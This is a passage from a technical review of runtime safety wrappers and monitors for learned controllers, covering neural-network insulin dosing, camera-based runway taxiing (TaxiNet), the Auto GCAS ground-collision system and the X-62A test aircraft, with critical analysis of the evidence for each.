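The study covered about 3,240 dosing decisions, but consecutive decisions in the same person are closely related. For unusual physiology, the relevant sample size is the fifteen participants. A trait found in one patient in 20 would be absent from a random group of that size 46 per cent of the time. This group was not random, because all participants already used a commercial automated system and the investigators excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year.

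The fixed schedule also left out many situations that make insulin dangerous at home, such as taking insulin for a meal and then not eating. If a sensor read too high, both controllers could overdose the patient, and a comparison between them might show no difference.

### A smaller network at home

A later network from the same university doses without meal announcements. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used the system, called AIDANET, for seven days of normal life and their usual treatment for another seven. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that the network uses 11 Kb of memory, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. Participants' glucose was in the target range 67.7 per cent of the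 time when they did not announce meals. Glucose averaged 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 under usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6 per cent.

Usual care meant a commercial system, so these figures compare two treatments and cannot isolate the effect of replacing the original algorithm with a network. The researchers isolated that effect with an open-loop comparison, calculating afterwards what the original algorithm would have commanded. Ninety-nine per cent of the network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of that amount. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 per cent is about three doses a day, and a safety case would need to include how far off those were.

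The network never deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, but this is limited evidence of safety. Both versions may stop insulin at that level, and the insulin that causes a low enters the body well before glucose falls that far. Agreement in the hour or two before a low would be more informative.

Studying six people for a week gives 1,008 participant-hours, almost four times as many as in the hotel. An event that never occurred in that time could still happen as often as once every two weeks. The University of Virginia expected to collect further performance and safety data from about 30 more people across the United States using its fully automated system.

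Castillo and colleagues report that two networks trained on their thinned-out data were the first neural networks that regulators cleared for clinical testing with direct control of insulin dosing in people. This clearance allows researchers to run trials but does not allow a company to sell the device.

### A learned controller with the pump's off switch as fallback

Phan and colleagues, working only in simulation, used a network that learns to dose by trial and error instead of imitating a controller. It learns inside a Simplex wrapper whose fallback is to switch the pump off. Their Neural Simplex Architecture adds to the basic design a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain the network after the fallback has taken over.

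The simulated patient follows three equations:

dx/dt = −kₐx + u

dI/dt = −kₑI + (kₐ/V)x

dG/dt = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃

The pump delivers insulin at rate u into the tissue under the skin, which holds an amount x. The insulin then enters the blood, where its concentration is I, and lowers G, the difference between the patient's glucose and 7.8 mmol/L (140 mg/dL). The other symbols are positive constants that vary between patients. When the pump stops, u is zero, but the insulin already in the tissue and blood continues to act.

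The monitor checks a dose by simulating the patient after that dose with the pump off. The simulation runs until glucose starts to rise, and Phan and colleagues take this to be the lowest point. If the simulated glucose drops below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) before then, the actual pump switches off.

This stopping rule can miss a glucose low after a large dose. When there is no insulin in the blood and G is below p₃/p₁, glucose rises in the third equation no matter how much insulin is waiting under the skin. Glucose can then fall once that insulin is absorbed, but the simulation will have stopped at the first rise. The designers could fix this by simulating until the insulin has worn off.

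The wrapper has to return control to the network eventually, because glucose will climb too high if the pump stays off. The monitor simulates the next ten steps with the network in control and returns control if it would not have to intervene in any of them. For a small rover that avoids obstacles, the same paper uses a simpler distance rule. At full speed, the fallback takes over when an obstacle is closer than 0.41 m, and the network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Both rules mainly prevent rapid switching. Safety does not depend on the exact rule, because the monitor still checks every action after the network regains control.

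### Learning from interventions

While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing doses, but the pump does not deliver them. A simulator predicts the outcome of each proposed dose, and the training program scores that outcome and slightly adjusts the network's parameters. For the artificial pancreas, the score penalises low glucose more than high glucose. Glucose 5 mmol/L below the reference scores −34.6, while 5 mmol/L above it scores −18.2.

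The network has to learn from its own bad proposals. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, networks that learned only from the wrapper's safe substitutes proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such proposals made none.

Phan and colleagues then tested each network without its wrapper, from the same 1,000 random starting states before and after retraining:

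| System | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before | After | Retraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 | 61 |
| Inverted pendulum | 976 | 0 | 4,477 |
| Rover | 100 | 8 | 70,974 |

The artificial pancreas improved most, but the researchers had deliberately trained its first network badly. With the wrapper in place, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the following 9,600. By the rule of three, the retrained network would need the fallback in fewer than about one run in 3,200 for this simulated patient and these starting states. The 61 updates are hard to reconcile with the fallback taking over in 250 runs, because the method updates the network at every step the fallback is in control.

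The average total score also rose, from 824 to 2,402. Much of this increase comes from longer runs, since a run ended at the first unrecoverable action. The average run length rose from 217 steps to the maximum of 500, so the score per step rose only from about 3.8 to 4.8.

The rover is probably a better guide to how retraining affects a network that already works fairly well. Retraining reduced its unrecoverable runs from 100 to 8, whereas three million more updates of ordinary training only reduced them to 78. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. Eight runs still failed after retraining, so the rover still needs its wrapper.

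### What stays guaranteed while the network changes

A Simplex wrapper's guarantee does not depend on the network inside it, so the lower limit of 4 mmol/L holds before, during and after retraining, provided the patient starts in a recoverable state and the monitor's calculations are right. Phan and colleagues also want glucose to stay below 11 mmol/L, but their monitor does not enforce that limit, and switching off the pump cannot prevent high glucose.

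Nothing guarantees that an update improves the network. After 20,000 updates, the rover had fewer unrecoverable runs than at the start, but it ran out of time more often (49 runs instead of 35) and its average score was lower. Phan and colleagues planned to look for statistical bounds on the improvement. Evidence from a clinical trial is similarly limited, because it applies only to the network as it was during the trial. Kovatchev hopes that future versions of the Virginia network will learn from each user's data. A wrapper's guarantee could still hold after such changes, but time in range would need to be measured again.

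The monitor's calculations are the weak point because they use the patient's constants and the exact amount of insulin in the tissue and blood. The simulation provides these values, but a real system measures only glucose and has to estimate the rest, which the paper acknowledges is error-prone. The simulation also covers only the background insulin between meals, not the much larger mealtime doses.

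Retraining cannot correct an error in the patient model, because the simulator that scores the network's proposals uses the same model as the monitor. If the model underestimates a patient's response to insulin, the monitor allows dangerous doses and training rewards the network for proposing them. As the network learns to stay within the monitor's limits, the monitor intervenes less often, and the system appears to be getting safer even though the limits are wrong for that patient.

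## Runway tracking: a camera network under runtime monitors

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that lets an aircraft steer itself along a runway. It estimates where the aircraft is from a camera picture, whereas the networks in the earlier cases take in measured quantities such as distances, loads or glucose levels. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Several groups have since used versions of it to study how camera networks fail and how well monitors detect the failures.

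### From a picture to a steering angle

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, p, and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees, θ. Both are positive to the right. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, analysed a version that taxis at 5 m/s and whose controller sets a steering angle of

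−0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

An aircraft 5 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers 3.7 degrees to the left.

This loop tolerates some errors. If the network always places the aircraft 1 m too far right, the aircraft settles 1 m left of the centreline. But if the network mistakes a marking 9 m right of the centreline for the centreline itself, it reports an aircraft 5 m right of the true line as 4 m left, and the controller steers further right. Later pictures do not correct the error as long as the network keeps measuring from the wrong line.

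*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network with about 100 layers and over two million parameters that takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels as input. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and a network with only 32 ReLU neurons, partly so that a verifier could analyse the network quickly.

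### Why no proof covers every picture

Damour and colleagues could check ACAS Xu box by box because it has few inputs and its table gives the right advisory at every grid point. A TaxiNet picture has 216,000 numbers, and most combinations are noise. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that it is hard even to define the set of valid pictures. An engineer would have to specify every image a real camera could take of a real runway, including ones with fog, tyre marks and shadows. There is also no table of right answers, and some pictures do not contain enough information to determine the aircraft's position.

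Researchers can still prove narrower claims, such as claims about small changes to known pictures. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter for this case. It shows that, without a filter, changes of at most 0.021 per pixel on the network's input scale can make the aircraft violate its safety constraint. A shadow or a new marking changes the picture far more than that.

Another option is to replace the camera and network with a small statistical model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the aircraft's offset into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 cells. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses test data to estimate how often the network reports one cell when the aircraft is in another, with upper and lower bounds to account for limited data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception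 Agents* (2025) has the network report a set of cells that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and its shield permits only actions allowed in every cell of the set. These guarantees depend on the images in service resembling the test images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore treats modelling the camera and network as the main challenge.

### The DARPA demonstration

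A team led by Darren Cofer at the aerospace company Collins put a safety wrapper around Boeing's system. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, gives two aims, which are to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid unnecessary stops there. The design follows the industry standard ASTM F3269 and uses four monitors:

| Monitor | What it calculates | When the system uses it |
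|---|---|---|
| GPS | Offset from the centreline, by adding up GPS velocity over time | First choice |
| Computer vision | Offset, by detecting the line with conventional image processing | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Offset, by adding up measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available, starting from their best estimate |
| Network confidence | Whether the picture resembles the training data | To help the system recover after slowing or stopping |

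A selector continually picks the offset estimate with the highest confidence, rather than having the monitors vote. The order of preference makes sense because errors grow at different rates. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity becomes 3 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration becomes only 0.5 m after 10 seconds, but 18 m after a minute, which is more than enough to put the aircraft off the runway.

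A second module, the contingency manager, predicts the aircraft's offset, including where it would come to rest if it braked. It then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The fallback is to brake, which works on the ground because a stationary aircraft cannot leave the runway. Slowing down first avoids some stops, since at half the speed the braking distance is a quarter as long. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall.

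The team used a tool to synthesise the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that they meet those specifications. Another tool checked that each part's guarantees match the assumptions of the parts that depend on it. The proof covers the switching logic but not the accuracy of its inputs. If the GPS monitor reports an error of 1 m when the real error is 6 m, a correct selector will still choose the GPS.

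To test the wrapper, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and steered at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both examples, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety when the network is defective. The examples support that conclusion for crude defects that an independent position estimate easily reveals, but they don't measure how often the monitor misses failures or triggers unneeded stops.

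Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for the GPS monitor. The computer vision monitor is a harder case because it has to find the same line in a picture from the same camera, so fog or a hidden line could cause both it and the network to fail. If it detects the wrong line and uses that line to correct the GPS position, the GPS monitor will also be wrong.

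### How statistical analysis sets the monitor's limits

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Yuning He and Johann Schumann first measured where tracking fails and then wrote the monitor's rules from the results. Their paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describes SYSAI, which uses a flight simulator to search for the limits of safe operation, and R2U2, which checks rules while the aircraft taxis.

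A full simulated run takes about three minutes, so testing 100 starting offsets with 100 headings each would take three weeks. SYSAI instead uses a few runs to fit a statistical model that predicts the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline for any starting offset and heading. It then picks new runs near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe starts, updates the model and repeats. For a limit of 40 ft (12 m), this produces a closed curve around the safe starting positions. R2U2 stores a simple shape that approximates this region, such as an ellipse, and checks that the aircraft starts inside it.

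Analysis with SYSAI also showed that tracking success depended strongly on the time of day. Tracking was satisfactory in the morning and better around noon, but after 2 pm the system effectively stopped working. By then the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the network's training pictures were all taken at 9 am. In response, He and Schumann added a rule that the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. By their own description, performance starts to drop half an hour before that cutoff.

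Many rules concern how long a condition lasts. One of them is

never for 10 seconds in a row: p > limit and θ > 0,

which means that an aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing further right. The delay prevents a single bad estimate from triggering the fallback, but an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees to the right travels 8.7 m sideways in that time. The rule also takes p and θ from the network it is supposed to check. If the network follows a marking on the right, it reports that the aircraft is left of the line, and the rule never triggers. R2U2 does receive some GPS data, such as the starting position and the speed down the runway, although He and Schumann do not treat these measurements as verified.

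When a rule fails, R2U2 can switch to a second network. In tests with a simulated patch of dirt on the lens, the first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain areas. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so R2U2 switches to it when dirt appears in one of those areas. He and Schumann use waiting times to prevent rapid switching. In one example, R2U2 switches only if the picture has stayed blurred for 10 seconds and the second network has been inactive for the previous 20. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops monitors that learn to take such context into account.

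The second network is not a fallback in the Simplex sense, because engineers cannot fully analyse it and it relies on the same dirty lens. *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) lists more conventional options, including dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and direction), stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. The paper does not report how often the complete monitor misses failures or intervenes unnecessarily.

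### Tracing failures to their causes

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran more than 4,000 closed-loop simulations of 30 seconds each. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always succeeded, so the network caused the failures, not the controller.

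To find out why the network failed, the researchers plotted the results against each condition. Performance was poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. Between 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely, because another runway crosses there and hides the markings. At 2 pm, the system did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds, even though the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. Brightness and shadow both change with the time of day, so the plots alone could not separate their effects. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

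Retraining on pictures from the whole range of conditions raised the success rate to 83 per cent and cut runway departures to 0.6 per cent. Performance became consistent throughout the day, but the network still failed at the crossing. The affected stretch is 7.5 per cent of the 2,000 m over which runs could start, so a network that always failed there could still succeed in over 90 per cent of runs, and the overall rate would hide the problem. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make the same point about a detector of people and vehicles on roads, and propose estimating failure separately for each situation. To address the failure at the crossing, Fremont and colleagues built a training set with more pictures from around it.

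Chakraborty and Bansal looked for failures by working backwards. Let l(x) be the distance from the aircraft to the edge of the runway in state x, negative once it has left, and let F(x) be the next state when the network steers. The smallest distance that the aircraft will have from then on is

V(x) = min{ l(x), V(F(x)) }.

If V(x) is negative, the aircraft will leave the runway. The program needs only one picture for each of about a million states, because it can reuse the value of the next state instead of simulating the rest of the run. The computation took 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

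In one cluster of failures, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline. When the researchers painted over the marking in the camera image, the aircraft completed its run. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see, but elsewhere on the runway darkness hid the centreline and caused new failures. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the side-marking failure once, so 100 random runs would miss it about half the time.

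Each mechanism suggests its own remedy, whereas an overall error rate suggests little beyond collecting more data:

| Failure mechanism | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's shadow enters the picture on clear afternoons | Fluctuations disappear with shadows switched off | Train on clear afternoons, or restrict operation when shadows are visible |
| A crossing runway hides the markings | Failures are concentrated at the crossing | Train on crossings, or use inertial sensors until the markings reappear |
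| The network follows a side marking | The aircraft stays on the runway when the marking is covered | Train on such markings, or compare the offset with GPS |
| The camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from the right-hand side | Failures are symmetrical when the position estimate is perfect | Add a camera on the left wing |

NASA's time limit is too crude a guard against shadows. It blocks cloudy afternoons, when shadows are faint and the system may work well. The shadow would enter the picture at other times on a runway with a different direction or in a different season.

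A mechanism found in one network may not apply to another, so engineers need to repeat the analysis after changing the network. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the backward search to five runways and found that the evening shadow had little effect on their version of the network. That version first averages each picture down to a lower resolution, which may explain the difference.

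Plotting conditions one by one becomes impractical as their number grows. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups failures automatically and gives the groups to a monitor based on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. The groups helped the monitor detect failures better, including in a test on 326 runs of an indoor robot.

### A monitor that uses the same camera

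Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise pictures that lead to a runway departure. The backward search showed that flagging pictures for which the network's position estimate is poor works badly. Some large errors were harmless because the controller later corrected the aircraft's course, while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. Flagging disagreement among five separately trained networks worked no better, because in some states all five were confidently wrong.

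The researchers therefore labelled a picture as a failure if the aircraft would leave the runway from that state. They trained the monitor, a second neural network, on 240,000 morning and night pictures of three runways. They then used conformal prediction to choose a threshold at which the monitor flagged 99.5 per cent of failure pictures not used in training. The same rate should hold for new failure pictures, provided they come from the same conditions. The monitor flags any picture to which it gives a failure probability of at least 1.9 per cent.

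The test used evening pictures, which were new to the monitor, and included two new runways. Each cell gives the result for clear and overcast skies:

| Airport | Runway in training data | Failure pictures flagged | All pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 99.5% / 98.3% | 90.5% / 94.8% |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.9% / 99.8% | 94.3% / 97.9% |
| Eielson | yes | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
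| Newark | no | 98.1% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 91.1% |
| San Francisco | no | 99.9% / 99.9% | 72.3% / 70.1% |

Half of the ten results fall short of 99.5 per cent, including three on training runways, although according to the paper's text those runways reached it. At San Francisco, the monitor with the stricter threshold caught nearly every failure, but more than a quarter of all pictures were safe ones that it flagged. With an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it caught at least 99.4 per cent of failures there and classified 15 to 18 per cent of pictures wrongly. The stricter threshold raised the share of failures caught by at most half a percentage point and added 12 percentage points of errors, almost all of them unneeded flags.

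The missed pictures cluster. If they were spread at random, they would matter little, because the monitor would probably flag the next one. Many lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Others show yellow lines, which appear on a test runway but on none of the training runways. The lines cause errors in TaxiNet, and the monitor often fails to flag these pictures. This is a common-cause failure, since both networks receive the same picture.

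One of the two fallbacks the researchers tried steers by a simulated GPS signal whenever the monitor flags an image. This greatly reduced the number of unsafe states, but it cannot help when the monitor misses a failure. Continuously comparing the GPS and camera positions, similar to Cofer's design, could catch such failures.

The other fallback reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged picture. It cut the share of unsafe states from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. At 25 pictures a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. If it pointed 10 degrees off the centreline, it would move 8.7 m sideways before stopping, so even a correct warning can come too late. The original analysis also looked only 10 seconds ahead. If the same limit applies here, part of the improvement could come from aircraft leaving the runway later rather than staying on it.

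Retraining TaxiNet on the failure pictures reduced the unsafe states by 20 per cent, even without a monitor. But it made the network worse in one region of a runway in Atlanta, where some runs still failed because another runway merges from the right.

The same choice of signals arises in recent work on landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of monitor: those that check the operating conditions, those that compare the input with the training data, and those that look for anomalies in the network's internal states or outputs. A clock or a GPS receiver can check some operating conditions without the camera, but the other two types depend on its images.

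*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals to check the network's outputs. The network marks several known points of the runway in the image, and the monitor tests whether a single aircraft position fits them all. In simulated faults that placed the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position, the mismatch clearly separated the faulty cases from normal ones. But the test detects errors only when the points are inconsistent with each other. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the points would be consistent and the monitor would accept the wrong position.

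## Fighter aircraft: automatic recovery around pilots and learned controllers

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and steers it away. The US Air Force has used it in ordinary service since 2014. It is a safety wrapper around a human pilot instead of a learned component. The Air Force has a different wrapper on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers have flown in practice dogfights with a pilot on board.

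### When Auto GCAS takes over

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As his instructor told him for the third time to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

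The fallback is always the same manoeuvre. The U.S. Air Force describes it as an abrupt roll to upright, followed by a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The monitor's task is to find the last moment at which this manoeuvre still works. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS, along with its altitude and motion.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
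3. It compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer above the ground.
4. If the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control. At the instant the path touches the buffer, the autopilot starts the recovery.

The system also warns the pilot first, as Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Because the monitor simulates the fallback, it doesn't need the recoverable set to be stored in advance.

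A simplified example shows how much height a recovery takes. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees at a constant 250 m/s and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 177 m during the roll. If it then pulls n g from a dive angle γ at speed v, the height it loses before it is level is

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where g is 9.81 m/s². For a 5 g pull this is 450 m, so the recovery must begin at least 627 m above the ground. If the aircraft managed only 4 g, it would need 770 m and would hit the ground unless the buffer covered the difference. As with the braking car, the guarantee depends on the wrapper's model of the fallback.

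Starting three seconds earlier would provide a generous margin, but it would mean taking over at 1,157 m. A pilot diving at a target on purpose would still have three seconds in which to pull out normally. The system's requirements rule out that kind of caution. Shapiro lists three, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
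2. **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing collisions comes last because an unneeded recovery can spoil an attack, and in close formation it could cause a collision with another aircraft. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog, and a pilot who had learned to expect needless interventions might do so when the danger was real.

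The F-22 has a simpler version of automatic recovery. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as the ground. This needs no terrain map, but it doesn't protect the aircraft over mountains that rise above the set altitude, and the pilot has to change the setting to fly lower.

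### Counting the saves

The Air Force had a working automatic recovery system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study he received listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

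Flight tests ended in autumn 2010. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the test pilots must have flown towards the ground deliberately. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about one in 560 for recoveries like those tested. This does not cover unneeded recoveries during ordinary flying.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system was introduced on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. Popular Science reported that it was on roughly two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s, nearly all its F-35As and all active F-22s. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The number of pilots saved already exceeds the 10 the Air Force had predicted over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet.

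Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement, because nobody can repeat the flight without the system. Popular Science describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only one of them, which happened over Alaska in June 2020. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and had not noticed the descent. Another Popular Science article reports two other incidents, over Nevada, in which the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery.

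Some of these pilots might have survived without Auto GCAS. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16V that lacked the system, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Radio calls from another pilot woke the unconscious pilot in time to climb away. If the aircraft had carried the system and it had pulled up first, investigators could reasonably have credited it with saving the pilot. The Arizona case is more convincing because the aircraft was seconds from the ground and its pilot had not responded to three calls.

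AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the type of accident that causes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths. A count of saves cannot confirm that percentage without the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Judging whether the system meets its second requirement would take the number of unneeded recoveries per flying hour. Mapes had found the same kind of gap in the earlier accident data.

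### What Auto GCAS cannot prevent

Auto GCAS uses GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, so an error in either could make a dangerous path look clear. In December 2023, an F-16C crashed in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight instruments, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. If Auto GCAS takes its position from the same unit, this is a common-cause failure that can disorient the pilot and also disable the wrapper when the pilot most needs it.

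Another Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor similarly told NOWnews that people should not assume the system would have prevented the accident. Auto GCAS relies on data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. In 2017 AFRL flight-tested a combined system designed to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions. It requires aircraft to exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes, and AFRL reported that the system was not in service because it lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations.

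Older aircraft are also harder to equip. Taiwan's F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers had to develop a partly digital flight computer before the software could command a recovery. After the January crash, the defence minister said installation should begin at the end of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would soon receive it.

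### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Reinforcement learning had produced strong agents for simulated dogfights, and in an August 2020 contest the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, four teams from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their software onto the X-62A and let it fly the aircraft. The X-62A has two seats and can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first flights used simulated opponents and weapons.

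The protection came from a wrapper that engineers had first proven in the late 1990s and that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things still seem to get worse for a moment, then slowly improve. The school left the trips unchanged for the learned controllers. Gray said every test flight had therefore counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

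This is a Simplex wrapper with a person as the last fallback, and it allowed very fast development. The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Changes on that scale would need extensive new verification under a conventional process, but here the trips kept the aircraft within its limits whichever version of the software was flying.

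The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes against a human-piloted F-16, culminating in a dogfight in September 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is the closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to react to a sudden turn towards the other aircraft, so the pilot has to judge the danger earlier, from how the pass develops.

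The trips would probably not help much in that situation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of what such a monitor checks, including airspeed, roll rate, load on the airframe and control-surface deflection. All of the examples describe the aircraft itself. An aircraft can be well within these limits and still be on a collision course, so keeping the two aircraft apart depends on other measures, such as test rules and the people on board.

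Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, which were one part of the programme. Neither Kohler nor DARPA reports how often the automatic trips disconnected a learned controller, or what minimum separation the test rules required. Without the number of trips, the absence of manual interventions does not show whether the controllers stayed far from the limits or the trips often had to stop them.

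### Finding hazards before the flight

Failures can also come from the connections between a learned controller, its wrapper, the crew and the sensors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures on paper. It treats an accident as a control problem, in which some part of the system gives a wrong command, a late one or none, even though every part may be working as designed.

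Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, a hypothetical test using the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, rather than to the flights of 2022 and 2023. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman into formation behind a lead aircraft. A safety filter based on control barrier functions adjusts the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the wingman inside the test area. The safety trips and a safety pilot provide further protection.

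The analysis goes from general to specific. One late command is enough to show all the steps:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that nobody will accept. There are five here: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed test.
2. **Hazards.** They identify states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that the aircraft comes closer than the minimum distance to another aircraft or the terrain. The matching constraint is that it must keep that distance.
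3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who commands what and who receives which information. The network sends its command to the filter. The filter sends the same command or the nearest safe one to a selector, which forwards either that command or the pilot's to the aircraft. The safety trips tell the selector when to switch to the pilot.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each arrow in the diagram, they ask when a command would be dangerous if someone gave it, if nobody gave it, if it came too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. One result is that the filter sends a correction too late to keep the aircraft apart.
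5. **Causal scenarios.** They look for ways this could happen. In one scenario, the filter's calculation takes longer than the time available in each control cycle.
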